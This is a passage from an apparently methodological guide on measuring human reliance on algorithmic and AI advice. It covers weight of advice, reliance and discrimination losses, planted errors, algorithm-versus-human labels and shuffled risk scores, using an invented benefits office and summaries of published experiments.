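Reporting both how often people accept right advice and how often they resist wrong advice matters because a change in the display can improve one at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept right advice than explanations that only highlighted features of the case. However, people who saw the examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

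A single combined score can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

#### When the advice is a number

For numerical advice, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

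weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a caseworker estimates a claimant's weekly income at £400, sees a recommended figure of £600 and settles on £450, the caseworker has given the advice a weight of 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The formula does not include the correct answer. If the claimant really earns £420, the caseworker's error grew from £20 to £30, so even a weight of 0.25 was too much.

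The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, give the example of a participant who first guessed 600, received the advice 544 and then answered 4,480, which works out to a weight of −69. They dropped weights above 5 or below −5, a cutoff that analysts should set before seeing the data. They also found that many participants either ignored the advice or adopted it outright. The average weight can therefore be near 0.5 when almost no participant's weight is, so a chart of all the weights is more informative.

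### A trial of three ways to reduce over-reliance

Bo and colleagues used these measures to test whether changes to a language model's advice helped people rely on it more sensibly. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

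Each participant received one of four versions of the advice:

- the plain advice with a short explanation;
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it;
- the same advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted;
- an argument that led towards an answer without stating it.

On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after advice. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would have been right 62.1% of the time. Highlighting and unstated answers both made people reject bad advice more often. They also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, though this was not statistically significant.

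To measure whether people could tell good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues divided the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. Only the reminder to verify raised the ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this result could easily be due to chance. In the hotel review experiment, the same ratio was about 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them.

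Even a real improvement in the ratio might not improve decisions. Suppose people receive 100 pieces of advice that would correct an error and 100 that would cause one. If they follow 60 of the helpful pieces and 40 of the harmful ones, the ratio is 1.5 and they gain a net 20 correct answers. If a warning reduces these numbers to 30 and 15, the ratio rises to 2 but the net gain falls to 15.

In the estimation task, the rate of reliance depended heavily on how reliance was defined. It was 79.7% of trials when any movement towards the advice counted, 60.7% when people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% when they had to adopt the advice almost completely. Bo and colleagues also counted switching from one wrong multiple-choice answer to another as over-reliance, although the person had not given up a correct answer. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with the over-reliance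 rate in the benefits office.

### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

People who receive algorithmic advice may have low accuracy for two reasons. They may follow the algorithm too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two using their ideal decision-maker, who picks either the person's own answer or the recommendation, whichever is more likely to be right.

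Suppose that 1,300 of the 2,080 claims on which caseworker and algorithm differ come from claimants with regular wages, and that the algorithm is right on 1,170 of them. The other 780 come from claimants with irregular earnings, and the algorithm is right on only 270. The ideal decision-maker would follow the algorithm on regular wages and the caseworker on irregular earnings, and so would follow the algorithm on 1,300 of the 2,080 claims, or 62.5%. Suppose also that real caseworkers follow half of the recommendations that differ from their own view, regardless of the type of earnings.

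| How the office decides | Right decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the caseworker's own answer | 6,400 | 80% |
| Always follow the algorithm | 7,200 | 90% |
| Choose ideally on each claim | 7,440 | 93% |
| Choose ideally, but follow the algorithm in only half of the disagreements | 7,232 | 90.4% |
| Real caseworkers | 6,800 | 85% |

The real caseworkers get 640 fewer claims right than the ideal. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts:

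reliance loss = 7,440 − 7,232 = 208 claims

discrimination loss = 7,232 − 6,800 = 432 claims.

Reliance loss is the performance caseworkers would lose by following the algorithm too rarely, even if they chose the best claims on which to follow it. Discrimination loss is the performance they lose by choosing the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources over using the better one alone, here 7,440 − 7,200, or 240 claims. This gives a reliance loss of about 0.87 and a discrimination loss of 1.8.

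The split describes the shortfall but does not predict the effect of a single remedy. If caseworkers followed every recommendation, they would gain 400 right decisions, far more than 208, even if they still could not tell regular from irregular cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the advice more often than the ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore not have addressed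 the main problem.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their answers as well as the AI's. An experiment like this can't reveal much about how well people combine their own judgement with an algorithm's. A small pilot that recorded how often people were right when the AI was wrong could have exposed the problem.

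The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to calculate when every case file is different. If the analyst treats each file as unique, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the correct answer in advance, and the discrimination loss includes errors that no real person could have avoided. Guo and colleagues used this as an upper limit and grouped similar cases to obtain a lower limit. Their conclusions held under both. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the algorithm's, so it does not fit numerical estimates in which people settle somewhere in between.

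### Whether a first answer changes the final one

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's recommendation together with the case, while others made a prediction before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first followed the algorithm at a rate closer to the ideal but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

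Bo and colleagues asked participants to answer before seeing the advice, partly because they feared that online workers would otherwise accept it without thinking, which would exaggerate over-reliance. That reasoning may not apply to a busy office where the recommendation appears as soon as a caseworker opens the claim. Asking staff there to answer first could make them look more careful than they usually are.

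To check whether asking for a first answer affects the final decision, an office can ask only a random half of its caseworkers for one and compare the final decisions of the two halves. Caseworkers should also decide a few claims twice without seeing any recommendation. If they change 5% of their answers on these claims, the analyst should not attribute all the changes after a recommendation to the advice.

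### How many errors to plant

How much people should rely on recommendations depends on what share of them are wrong. If caseworkers judge 80% of claims correctly regardless of what the algorithm recommends, they should defer to it much less in disagreements as its error rate rises.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | How often the algorithm is right when it and the caseworker differ |
|---|---|
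| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |

A caseworker who can't tell good recommendations from bad should follow all of them when 10% are wrong, the office's normal error rate, but none of them when half are wrong. Half of the recommendations are wrong in the test with three equal arms, so caseworkers who keep their usual habits will look gullible, while those who notice the errors may become more suspicious than they are at work. The measured rate of over-reliance could therefore be too high or too low.

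The hotel review experiment had the same problem. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but participants saw advice that was right only half the time, because the researchers selected equal numbers of its right and wrong answers. Using an algorithm's real mistakes keeps the errors realistic, but those cases then never appear with correct advice unless the experimenter writes it.

A more realistic test would plant fewer errors but be less precise. Each caseworker could decide 20 claims without a recommendation, 34 with a right one and 6 with a wrong one. Only 15% of recommendations would be wrong, but the office would have 240 decisions with wrong recommendations instead of 800. It could also randomly assign some caseworkers a higher share of wrong recommendations, to learn how quickly staff become suspicious.

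The timing of the errors also matters. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which gave radiologists a reason to trust the system. This order suits a test of a tool that staff have used successfully for months, but it could exaggerate over-reliance on a tool that is new to them. Analysing each person's first planted error separately shows how they respond before the test has made them wary.

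### How obvious to make them

An office could get almost any rate of over-reliance by choosing how easy its planted errors are to spot. Few caseworkers would accept a recommendation to refuse a claim for lack of identification when a passport copy is on the first page, but many would accept one that depends on a small mistake in a self-employed claimant's accounts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

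The arm without recommendations gives a rough measure of each claim's difficulty. If 95% of caseworkers decide a claim correctly alone, those who get it wrong after a bad recommendation could probably have decided it correctly themselves. If only half do, the claim is hard, and a bad recommendation has fewer correct decisions to overturn. Reporting over-reliance separately for easy and hard claims is more useful than reporting one average, which depends on the mix of claims the experimenter chose.

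Planted errors should also resemble the tool's real mistakes. Reversing a correct recommendation may produce an error the algorithm would never make, or leave an explanation on the screen that supports the opposite decision. The live system's logged errors are the best source of examples. For a chat assistant, the experimenter has to supply a plausible argument for the wrong answer, as Bo and colleagues did.

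A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same method as the Pakistani one but made errors easier to notice. It gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians in one arm also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light based on three other language models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both kinds of information together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the warnings on individual cases from that of the general accuracy figure.

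### Test items in live work

Airport security tests screeners with planted threats during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds the image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. Real threats are so rare that managers could hardly measure detection without these images. The test measures whether screeners notice a threat, not whether they defer to an algorithm.

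A wrong recommendation on a live claim could deprive someone of money, so a benefits office could adapt the method by adding closed or invented claims to the normal queue, some of them with wrong recommendations. The software would stop any decision on these test claims from taking effect. To make the same comparisons as in the laboratory, the office would also need some test claims with right recommendations and some with none.

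Suppose each caseworker receives 12 test claims among 200 real ones, four in each arm. The office would collect 160 decisions on claims with planted wrong recommendations from its 40 caseworkers, while the share of wrong recommendations they see would rise only from 10% to about 11.5%. Caseworkers would also work under their usual time pressure, which is hard to reproduce in a separate exercise.

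The main practical difficulty is making planted cases look real. Staff may recognise a test claim by an old date or a claimant who can't be reached by phone, and then check it with unusual care. Feedback also changes later behaviour. Telling screeners at once that they have missed a planted weapon can help keep them alert, but a caseworker who learns of a planted error may distrust later recommendations. An office that wants to measure existing over-reliance should therefore withhold the results until the test ends.

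## Labelling the same advice as algorithmic or human

In a test of labels, the experimenter keeps the advice the same and randomises only the source named beside it.

In the invented benefits office, a senior caseworker reviews closed claims for which the office already knows the correct answers. The office picks 60 on which she and the algorithm made the same recommendation, 54 of them right and 6 wrong. The screen shows each recommendation under the heading "claims algorithm" or "senior caseworker", and either heading is true because both made that recommendation. The wording, explanation and layout stay identical. If the algorithm's advice came with a percentage and the caseworker's with a sentence of reasons, the test would measure the effect of the whole presentation, not just the label.

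### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose the 40 caseworkers each decide all 60 claims, ten under each of six versions of the screen. Each version then has 400 decisions.

| What the caseworker sees | Decisions that match the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 74% |
| Recommendation with no source | 83% |
| Recommendation from "claims algorithm" | 81% |
| Recommendation from "senior caseworker" | 87% |
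| Recommendation from "claims algorithm, right on 90% of these claims" | 85% |
| Recommendation from "senior caseworker, right on 90% of these claims" | 86% |

The basic test of algorithm aversion or appreciation compares how often people follow the same advice when it is labelled as algorithmic and when it is labelled as human. The caseworkers' decisions matched the recommendation 6 percentage points less often under the algorithm label than under the senior caseworker label, so they were averse to the algorithm relative to a senior colleague. This comparison can't show whether the algorithm label put them off or the senior caseworker label made the advice more persuasive.

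Comparing the algorithm label with no stated source measures the effect of disclosing that advice comes from an algorithm. Here disclosure lowers agreement by only 2 points, which suggests that the senior caseworker's name accounts for most of the 6 points. But the result depends on what people assume when they see no source. Caseworkers who have only received recommendations from software will assume that unlabelled advice comes from software too, so the label will have little effect even if they dislike algorithms.

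Disclosure can matter more when people would otherwise assume they are dealing with a person. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional human agent, but purchases fell once it disclosed it was a machine. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 points when the description did not mention AI and 3.66 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. That experiment measured the public's opinion of physicians who use AI and did not test how physicians act on its advice.

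Stating the source's accuracy shows how much of the label's effect comes from what people assume about the source's competence. In the office, it raises agreement by 4 points for the algorithm and lowers it by 1 for the senior caseworker, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1. The caseworkers had apparently underrated the algorithm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems with a higher stated or observed accuracy. A study that gave an accuracy figure only for the algorithm would mix the effect of the source with the effect of the figure.

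Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, gives a model that helps to interpret the remaining gap. It describes how much more highly a person values an answer from a human than an identical answer from an algorithm:

gap = w × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

w = precision of prior belief / (precision of prior belief + precision of the evidence in the answer itself).

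Precision is the inverse of variance, so w is close to 1 when people can hardly judge the answer for themselves and close to 0 when its quality is obvious. If caseworkers are told that both sources are equally accurate and believe it, the first part of the gap disappears, and any remaining gap reflects a dislike of one source.

These comparisons don't show whether the advice helps, because all the labelled versions contain the same recommendations. To find that out, the office still has to compare the share of correct decisions made with and without a recommendation.

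If we treat decisions as independent, the 6-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points. The 5-point drop in the gap, from 6 points to 1, has an interval of about −2 to 12, so it could easily be due to chance. Finding out why staff are averse to algorithmic advice takes a much larger test than finding out whether they are.

### Experiments with lay people

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested the assumption, held by many researchers for decades, that people distrust algorithms. They gave people identical numerical advice labelled as algorithmic or human and calculated the weight of advice, which is how far each person moved from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

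| Task | Participants | Weight under algorithm label | Weight under human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's body weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess body weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

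Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice in every task, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the three tasks with a reported effect size. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 0.12 less.

One reason for the mistaken expectation may be that earlier experiments often asked people to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. Overconfident people will choose their own whatever the alternative. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative to the algorithm was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Many earlier findings of aversion also came from people who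 had just seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas these participants had no information about its past performance.

#### Harder tasks and worse advice

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether a task's difficulty changes the effect of the label. In three experiments with 1,500 people in all, participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The advice was labelled as coming from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or as "the average guess of 5000 other people". In the first experiment, each person saw only one label, and the algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.11 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.16). In the second, each person saw both labels, and the increase was 0.07.

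In all three experiments, the algorithm label increased the weight people gave the advice more for hard photographs than for easy ones, but the difference was only about 0.04.

The third experiment also varied the quality of the advice, which was correct half the time and twice the true number the other half. Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice under both labels, but the drop was larger under the algorithm label (more than 0.14, compared with 0.11).

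Labels can also change how people work before they see the advice on each item. In the first experiment, people who were told the advice came from an algorithm spent less time on their initial guesses and were more confident in them. The groups did not differ on the first photograph, before anyone had received advice, so the difference developed as people worked with the labelled source.

#### Beliefs about who is better at the task

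People may follow whichever source they believe is better at the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave online participants advice labelled as coming from either people or an AI. They told all participants that the source was 80% accurate, and identified it with a small picture of a person or a computer.

| Task | Participants | Source they thought better at it | Changed their answer under AI label | Changed their answer under human label |
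|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | 147 | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Identify a city from a photograph | 94 | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Identify someone's income bracket from census data | 98 | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Recognise sarcasm | 97 | Human | 34.0% | 39.8% |

The label affected whether people changed their answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in how far people moved their answer, among those who changed it. They propose that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that the source matters mainly for the first decision.

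Both labels came with the same accuracy figure, so stating equal accuracy evidently does not guarantee that people will treat the advice equally. Participants may have doubted the figure, or thought it applied less well to sarcasm than to paintings. In further tests with the paintings, the researchers changed the stated accuracy to 65% or 95%. The link between people's beliefs about the source and their use of its advice disappeared at 65% and reversed at 95%, so the link may not be reliable. Because every participant saw an accuracy figure, the study can't show the effect of giving one.

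### Professionals who discount all advice

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals, most of whom worked on national security for the American government and made forecasts at work more often than the lay people did. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The human advice on the forecasts came from competitors in a forecasting tournament.

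The lay people again gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave algorithmic advice much less weight than the lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also heavily discounted human advice, so this was not algorithm aversion. The two groups differed in other ways, such as age and sex, so expertise may not explain the whole contrast.

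Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated their experiment with 37 dermatologists who judged from a photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy. The dermatologists changed their answers 29.7% of the time when the advice was labelled as AI and 29.8% when it was labelled as human. Their accuracy rose by about 6 points in both groups. With so few dermatologists, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also point out that doctors usually get human advice from a colleague they know and trust, which an anonymous human label doesn't reproduce.

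### How the description can reverse the result

A test of labels compares one description of a human with one description of an algorithm. *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) showed that changing these descriptions is enough to turn algorithm appreciation into algorithm aversion. Hou and Jung ran almost identical experiments with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

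| | Human adviser | Algorithmic adviser | Weight of human advice | Weight of algorithmic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Another online worker who had scored higher than most participants | An AI that had scored higher than most participants | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Second experiment | A group of experts with long experience | An algorithm that combined several online workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

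Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the software generated the advice by shifting each person's first answer up or down by 6 to 9 points. This kept everyone about equally far from the advice, so distance could not influence how credible they found it. Because the advice carried no information about the correct answer, the experiments can't show whether following it would have been sensible.

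A third experiment compared three descriptions of each source.

| Human adviser | Weight of advice | Algorithmic adviser | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 | AI that had scored higher than most | 0.61 |
| Randomly chosen person | 0.44 | Randomly chosen computer | 0.56 |
| Online worker who had scored higher than most | 0.41 | Algorithm that combined workers' answers | 0.51 |

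Overall, the human and algorithmic advisers did not differ significantly (0.52 and 0.56). A researcher who tested only the AI against the online worker would have reported algorithm appreciation, and one who tested only the combining algorithm against the experts would have reported aversion. How the human was described made more difference than how the algorithm was described.

Hou and Jung found the same pattern in earlier research. Studies that reported aversion had usually compared the algorithm with a doctor or another expert, while those that reported appreciation had usually compared it with other participants or ordinary people. Logg and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since most of their human advisers were earlier participants.

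The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Hou and Jung kept only 47 of 120 participants in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They excluded people who failed an attention check, moved well away from the advice or moved far beyond it. They set these rules in advance, so they could not choose exclusions to suit the result, but the remaining participants were unusually attentive, and the rules removed some of the strongest reactions against advice.

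### Why ratings and decisions can diverge

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each doctor received accurate advice on six patients and inaccurate advice on two. Half of the doctors saw the advice labelled as coming from an AI, and the rest saw it labelled as coming from an experienced radiologist. This design can show whether the label makes doctors more or less likely to follow inaccurate advice.

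The radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when it carried the human label (standard error 0.15), about half the difference between their ratings of accurate and inaccurate advice. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between the labels. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, whether the advice was accurate or not. Diagnoses were more often correct when the advice was accurate. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both patients for whom the advice was inaccurate.

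Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. Some radiologists may have given the answer they considered more acceptable. Advice can also influence people by directing their attention. A doctor who has just read that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung may look for signs of one, whether the advice is labelled as algorithmic or human.

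The label may have affected diagnoses even though the study found no effect. For the radiologists, the estimate is compatible with odds of a correct diagnosis from about 0.9 to 2.2 times as high under one label as under the other. It is safer to conclude that ratings were a poor guide to decisions here than that doctors always treat the two sources alike.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, which attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, found a similar difference between two questions. The attributed source explained about 3% of the relevant variation in how credible people found the advice, but only 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the story should take it. Both questions measured opinions, not what people would do with advice about their own health.

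An office should therefore treat the decision as the main outcome and ask for ratings of the source only afterwards. Asking for ratings before people decide could also make them think harder about the label than they would at work.

### What later experiments add

Antoniou's experiment used answers from newer AI systems. In March 2025, 349 people in the UK judged whether each of five answers to economic questions was correct. They read that the answers came from human economists or AI chatbots, or saw no source. Half the participants judged answers to objective questions with clear mathematical solutions, and the other half to more subjective questions about policy. Antoniou found no significant difference in their judgements between the human and AI labels for either kind of question.

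For the objective questions, Antoniou also tested whether the two labels were practically equivalent. The score was the number of answers a person judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect, so it could range from −5 to 5. The test treated any average difference smaller than 1.5 as negligible. Changing one judgement moves the score by 2, so this margin corresponds to three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. The result rules out a very large preference, but a smaller one that would matter to an office remains possible.

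*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* asked people for sports-related assessments about the 2024 Olympic Games and labelled supporting information as coming from an AI or an expert. People were slightly more confident in their assessments when they saw the AI label. They were also more confident with information from either source than with none. Higher confidence does not show that they used the information more or that their assessments were better.

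These results don't support a general aversion to algorithms. They don't clearly confirm the appreciation that Logg and colleagues found either, because judging a finished answer and reporting confidence are different from revising an estimate. In both experiments the human was an expert, and older studies usually found aversion in that case. People may now think more highly of AI. The label may also matter less when people can examine an answer themselves, as Antoniou's model predicts.

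Evidence from professionals is harder to interpret when the study did not randomise the label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who wrote it, then guessed whether the author was an expert or an AI. They could not tell the two apart, and overall they preferred the AI's advice, yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. Believing that a human wrote the advice may have raised their opinion of it, or they may equally have guessed that the advice they liked best came from an expert. Randomly assigning the label would have separated these explanations.

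### Designing the comparison

The human adviser in the experiment should be the one people would otherwise consult. If the benefits office is deciding whether to replace second opinions from senior staff with software, "senior caseworker" is the right label. The result will then apply to senior caseworkers and this algorithm. An office that wants to know how staff respond to algorithms more generally should use several descriptions of each source and report the results for each pair.

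Giving both sources the same description does not make people treat them equally. In Hou and Jung's first experiment, both advisers had scored higher than most participants, but people still gave the AI more weight. For a fair comparison, the advice must also draw on the same amount of information. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues compared one randomly chosen participant with an algorithm that averaged 314 participants' estimates. People gave the algorithm more weight (0.34 against 0.24), but an average of 314 estimates deserves more weight than a single guess. According to the researchers, people should have moved halfway towards the single guess and all the way to the average, so they made too little use of the algorithm even while showing algorithm appreciation.

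If the labels state an accuracy, the figure should be the same for both labels, true, and relevant to the cases in the test. The algorithm's accuracy on all claims would mislead caseworkers if the office had selected unusually difficult claims for the test. Testing each label with and without the figure shows whether beliefs about accuracy explain the label's effect. Since caseworkers may not believe the figure, the office should also ask them, after the last claim, how often they think each source is right.

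The office needs to know whether caseworkers noticed the label. If each caseworker sees only one label during the test, the office can ask them after their last claim where the recommendations came from. Asking earlier would draw attention to the label. If 60% answer correctly and the label affects only those who noticed it, a 3-point difference between the arms implies a 5-point difference among those people (3 divided by 0.6, the same adjustment as for the chat assistant).

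Here too, the main comparison should be by assigned arm, including participants who answer the question wrongly. People may notice one label more readily than the other, so excluding those who answer wrongly could leave, say, mostly careful readers in one arm and a broader mix in the other. Bogert and colleagues used such a check to exclude participants in their first experiment.

The check should also test whether people understood the distinction the experimenter intended. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* asked participants to rate how autonomous the source of a medical consultation was, with lower numbers meaning more autonomous. The averages were 2.71 for an autonomous AI, 3.20 for an AI with human involvement and 5.52 for a human physician. Participants clearly saw the two AI systems as more like each other than like the physician. Similar decisions under the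 two AI labels would therefore be weak evidence that human involvement makes no difference.

Finally, some cases should come with no advice, because identical decisions under both labels could mean that staff are following both sources or ignoring both. In the office's test, agreement was 74% without a recommendation, which shows that the advice changed decisions under every label. Gaube and colleagues had no arm without advice, so they could not show how the doctors would have done alone.

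### False labels and truthful alternatives

Many of these experiments used false labels. Human experts wrote all the advice in Gaube and colleagues' study, including the advice labelled as AI. Hou and Jung invented their advisers and told participants so afterwards. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed lay participants the average of about 50 people's answers as advice, even when the label attributed it to an AI. The dermatologists received advice from a real AI model, so the human label was false.

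False labels let an experimenter present any advice as coming from any source. But participants cannot fully consent to an experiment that misleads them about its content, and some may see through the deception and ignore the label. If an employer runs the experiment, its staff will go on using the real system afterwards. Once caseworkers learn that a "senior caseworker" never saw the claims, they may doubt later labels, even true ones. On a live claim, a false label would also leave a misleading record of the advice behind the decision.

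Logg and colleagues avoided false labels by using the average of earlier participants' estimates as the advice. They could truthfully attribute it to other people or to an algorithm, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The algorithm label could still mislead, because participants read only that "an algorithm" had made the estimate, and most probably imagined something more sophisticated.

Antoniou took questions that academic economists had already answered, collected responses from several chatbots, and selected ones that matched, so both sources had really given each answer. The benefits office does the same when it uses claims on which the senior caseworker and the algorithm agree. It can also tell staff beforehand that the screen may name only one of several sources that gave the same advice. This is more open, but it may weaken the label's effect, because a caseworker who sees "claims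 algorithm" will know that a colleague may have agreed.

Using only shared recommendations changes which errors appear. If the senior caseworker makes the same mistakes as her colleagues did on the office's original 8,000 claims, she and the algorithm agree on 5,920, and their shared recommendation is right on 97% of them. The office can restore a 10% error rate by drawing more cases from the 160 claims that both got wrong. But the 640 claims that only the algorithm got wrong can never appear with a truthful human label, and a human decision-maker is best placed to catch those errors. Staff might respond differently to the algorithm's label on those claims.

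If the office mainly wants to study those errors, it can name the algorithm in one arm and give no source in the other. Everything stated on both screens is true, and the office needs no human adviser. The test measures the effect of disclosing that the advice comes from an algorithm, and its result will depend on where caseworkers think the unlabelled advice comes from. The office can ask them about this at the end.

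## Shuffling, swapping and altering the score

Suppose the benefits office's screen shows a score from 0% to 100%, the predicted chance that a claimant is ineligible. Caseworkers refuse most claims with high scores and grant most with low ones. Like agreement with a recommendation, this pattern could appear even if nobody read the scores. To learn how much the score itself affects decisions, the office has to change the score while keeping the claim the same.

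| What the office does | Display for a claim that the algorithm scores at 70% | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the score | Nothing | Effect of having a score at all |
| Shuffles scores among claims | Another claim's score, perhaps 20% | Effect of a number unconnected with the claim |
| Shifts the score at random | 60% or 80% | Change in decisions for each added point |
| Swaps in another model's score | Perhaps 62% | Effect of an arbitrary choice between two sound models |
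| Exaggerates or understates certainty | 84% or 60% | Effect of an over- or under-confident display |
| Coarsens the score | "Above 50%" | Effect of giving less detail |

Hiding and shuffling both remove all the information in the score, but caseworkers know when a score is hidden and may not know when it is shuffled. Exaggerating the scores keeps the claims in the same order, so anyone who knew the rule could recover the original numbers. Coarsening the scores removes the differences within each band but shows nothing false.

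### How shuffling isolates the number

The table below shows eight claims. The shuffle deals out the same eight scores again at random.

| Claim | Decision without a score | Algorithm's own score | Shuffled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | Refuse | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Refuse | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | Grant | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | Grant | 40% | 80% |
| 6 | Grant | 30% | 10% |
| 7 | Refuse | 20% | 60% |
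| 8 | Grant | 10% | 40% |

Without seeing any scores, caseworkers refuse three of the four claims that the algorithm scores above 50% and one of the four that it scores below, a gap of 50 percentage points that the scores can't have caused. After the shuffle, claims 2, 4, 5 and 7 have the high scores. Caseworkers who see no scores refuse two of those four and two of the other four, so there is no gap. Any gap that appears when caseworkers see the shuffled scores is therefore caused by the scores.

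A real shuffle of eight claims would rarely balance the two groups this evenly, but a shuffle of thousands comes close. Suppose the 40 caseworkers each decide 50 closed claims with shuffled scores. They refuse 50% of the 1,000 claims that show a score above 50% and 38% of the 1,000 that show a lower one. The estimated effect of showing a high score is a 12-percentage-point increase in refusals, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 16 points if we treat decisions as independent.

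Shuffling can put a 95% risk score beside a flawless claim, and a caseworker who sees this may decide that the software is broken and ignore it from then on. The office can avoid most such mismatches by shuffling only among claims with similar scores, then comparing high and low numbers within each group. The displayed numbers then vary less, so the test needs more claims.

### When responsiveness counts as over-reliance

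The 12-point effect shows that caseworkers respond to the score, but it does not show that they were wrong to do so. Suppose that 20% of all claimants are ineligible, and that a caseworker who has read the file puts the chance for this one at 40%. The screen shows 80%, and the office has told staff that its scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of claimants with this score turn out to be ineligible. If the file and the score were independent evidence, the caseworker should combine them like this:

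odds of ineligibility = 0.25 × 2.7 × 16 ≈ 10.7, or a chance of about 91%.

The odds for an average claimant are 0.25 (20 to 80). The file multiplies these odds by 2.7, and a calibrated score of 80% would multiply them by 16. Given what the caseworker has been told, refusing the claim is reasonable, even though the shuffled score is unrelated to this claimant.

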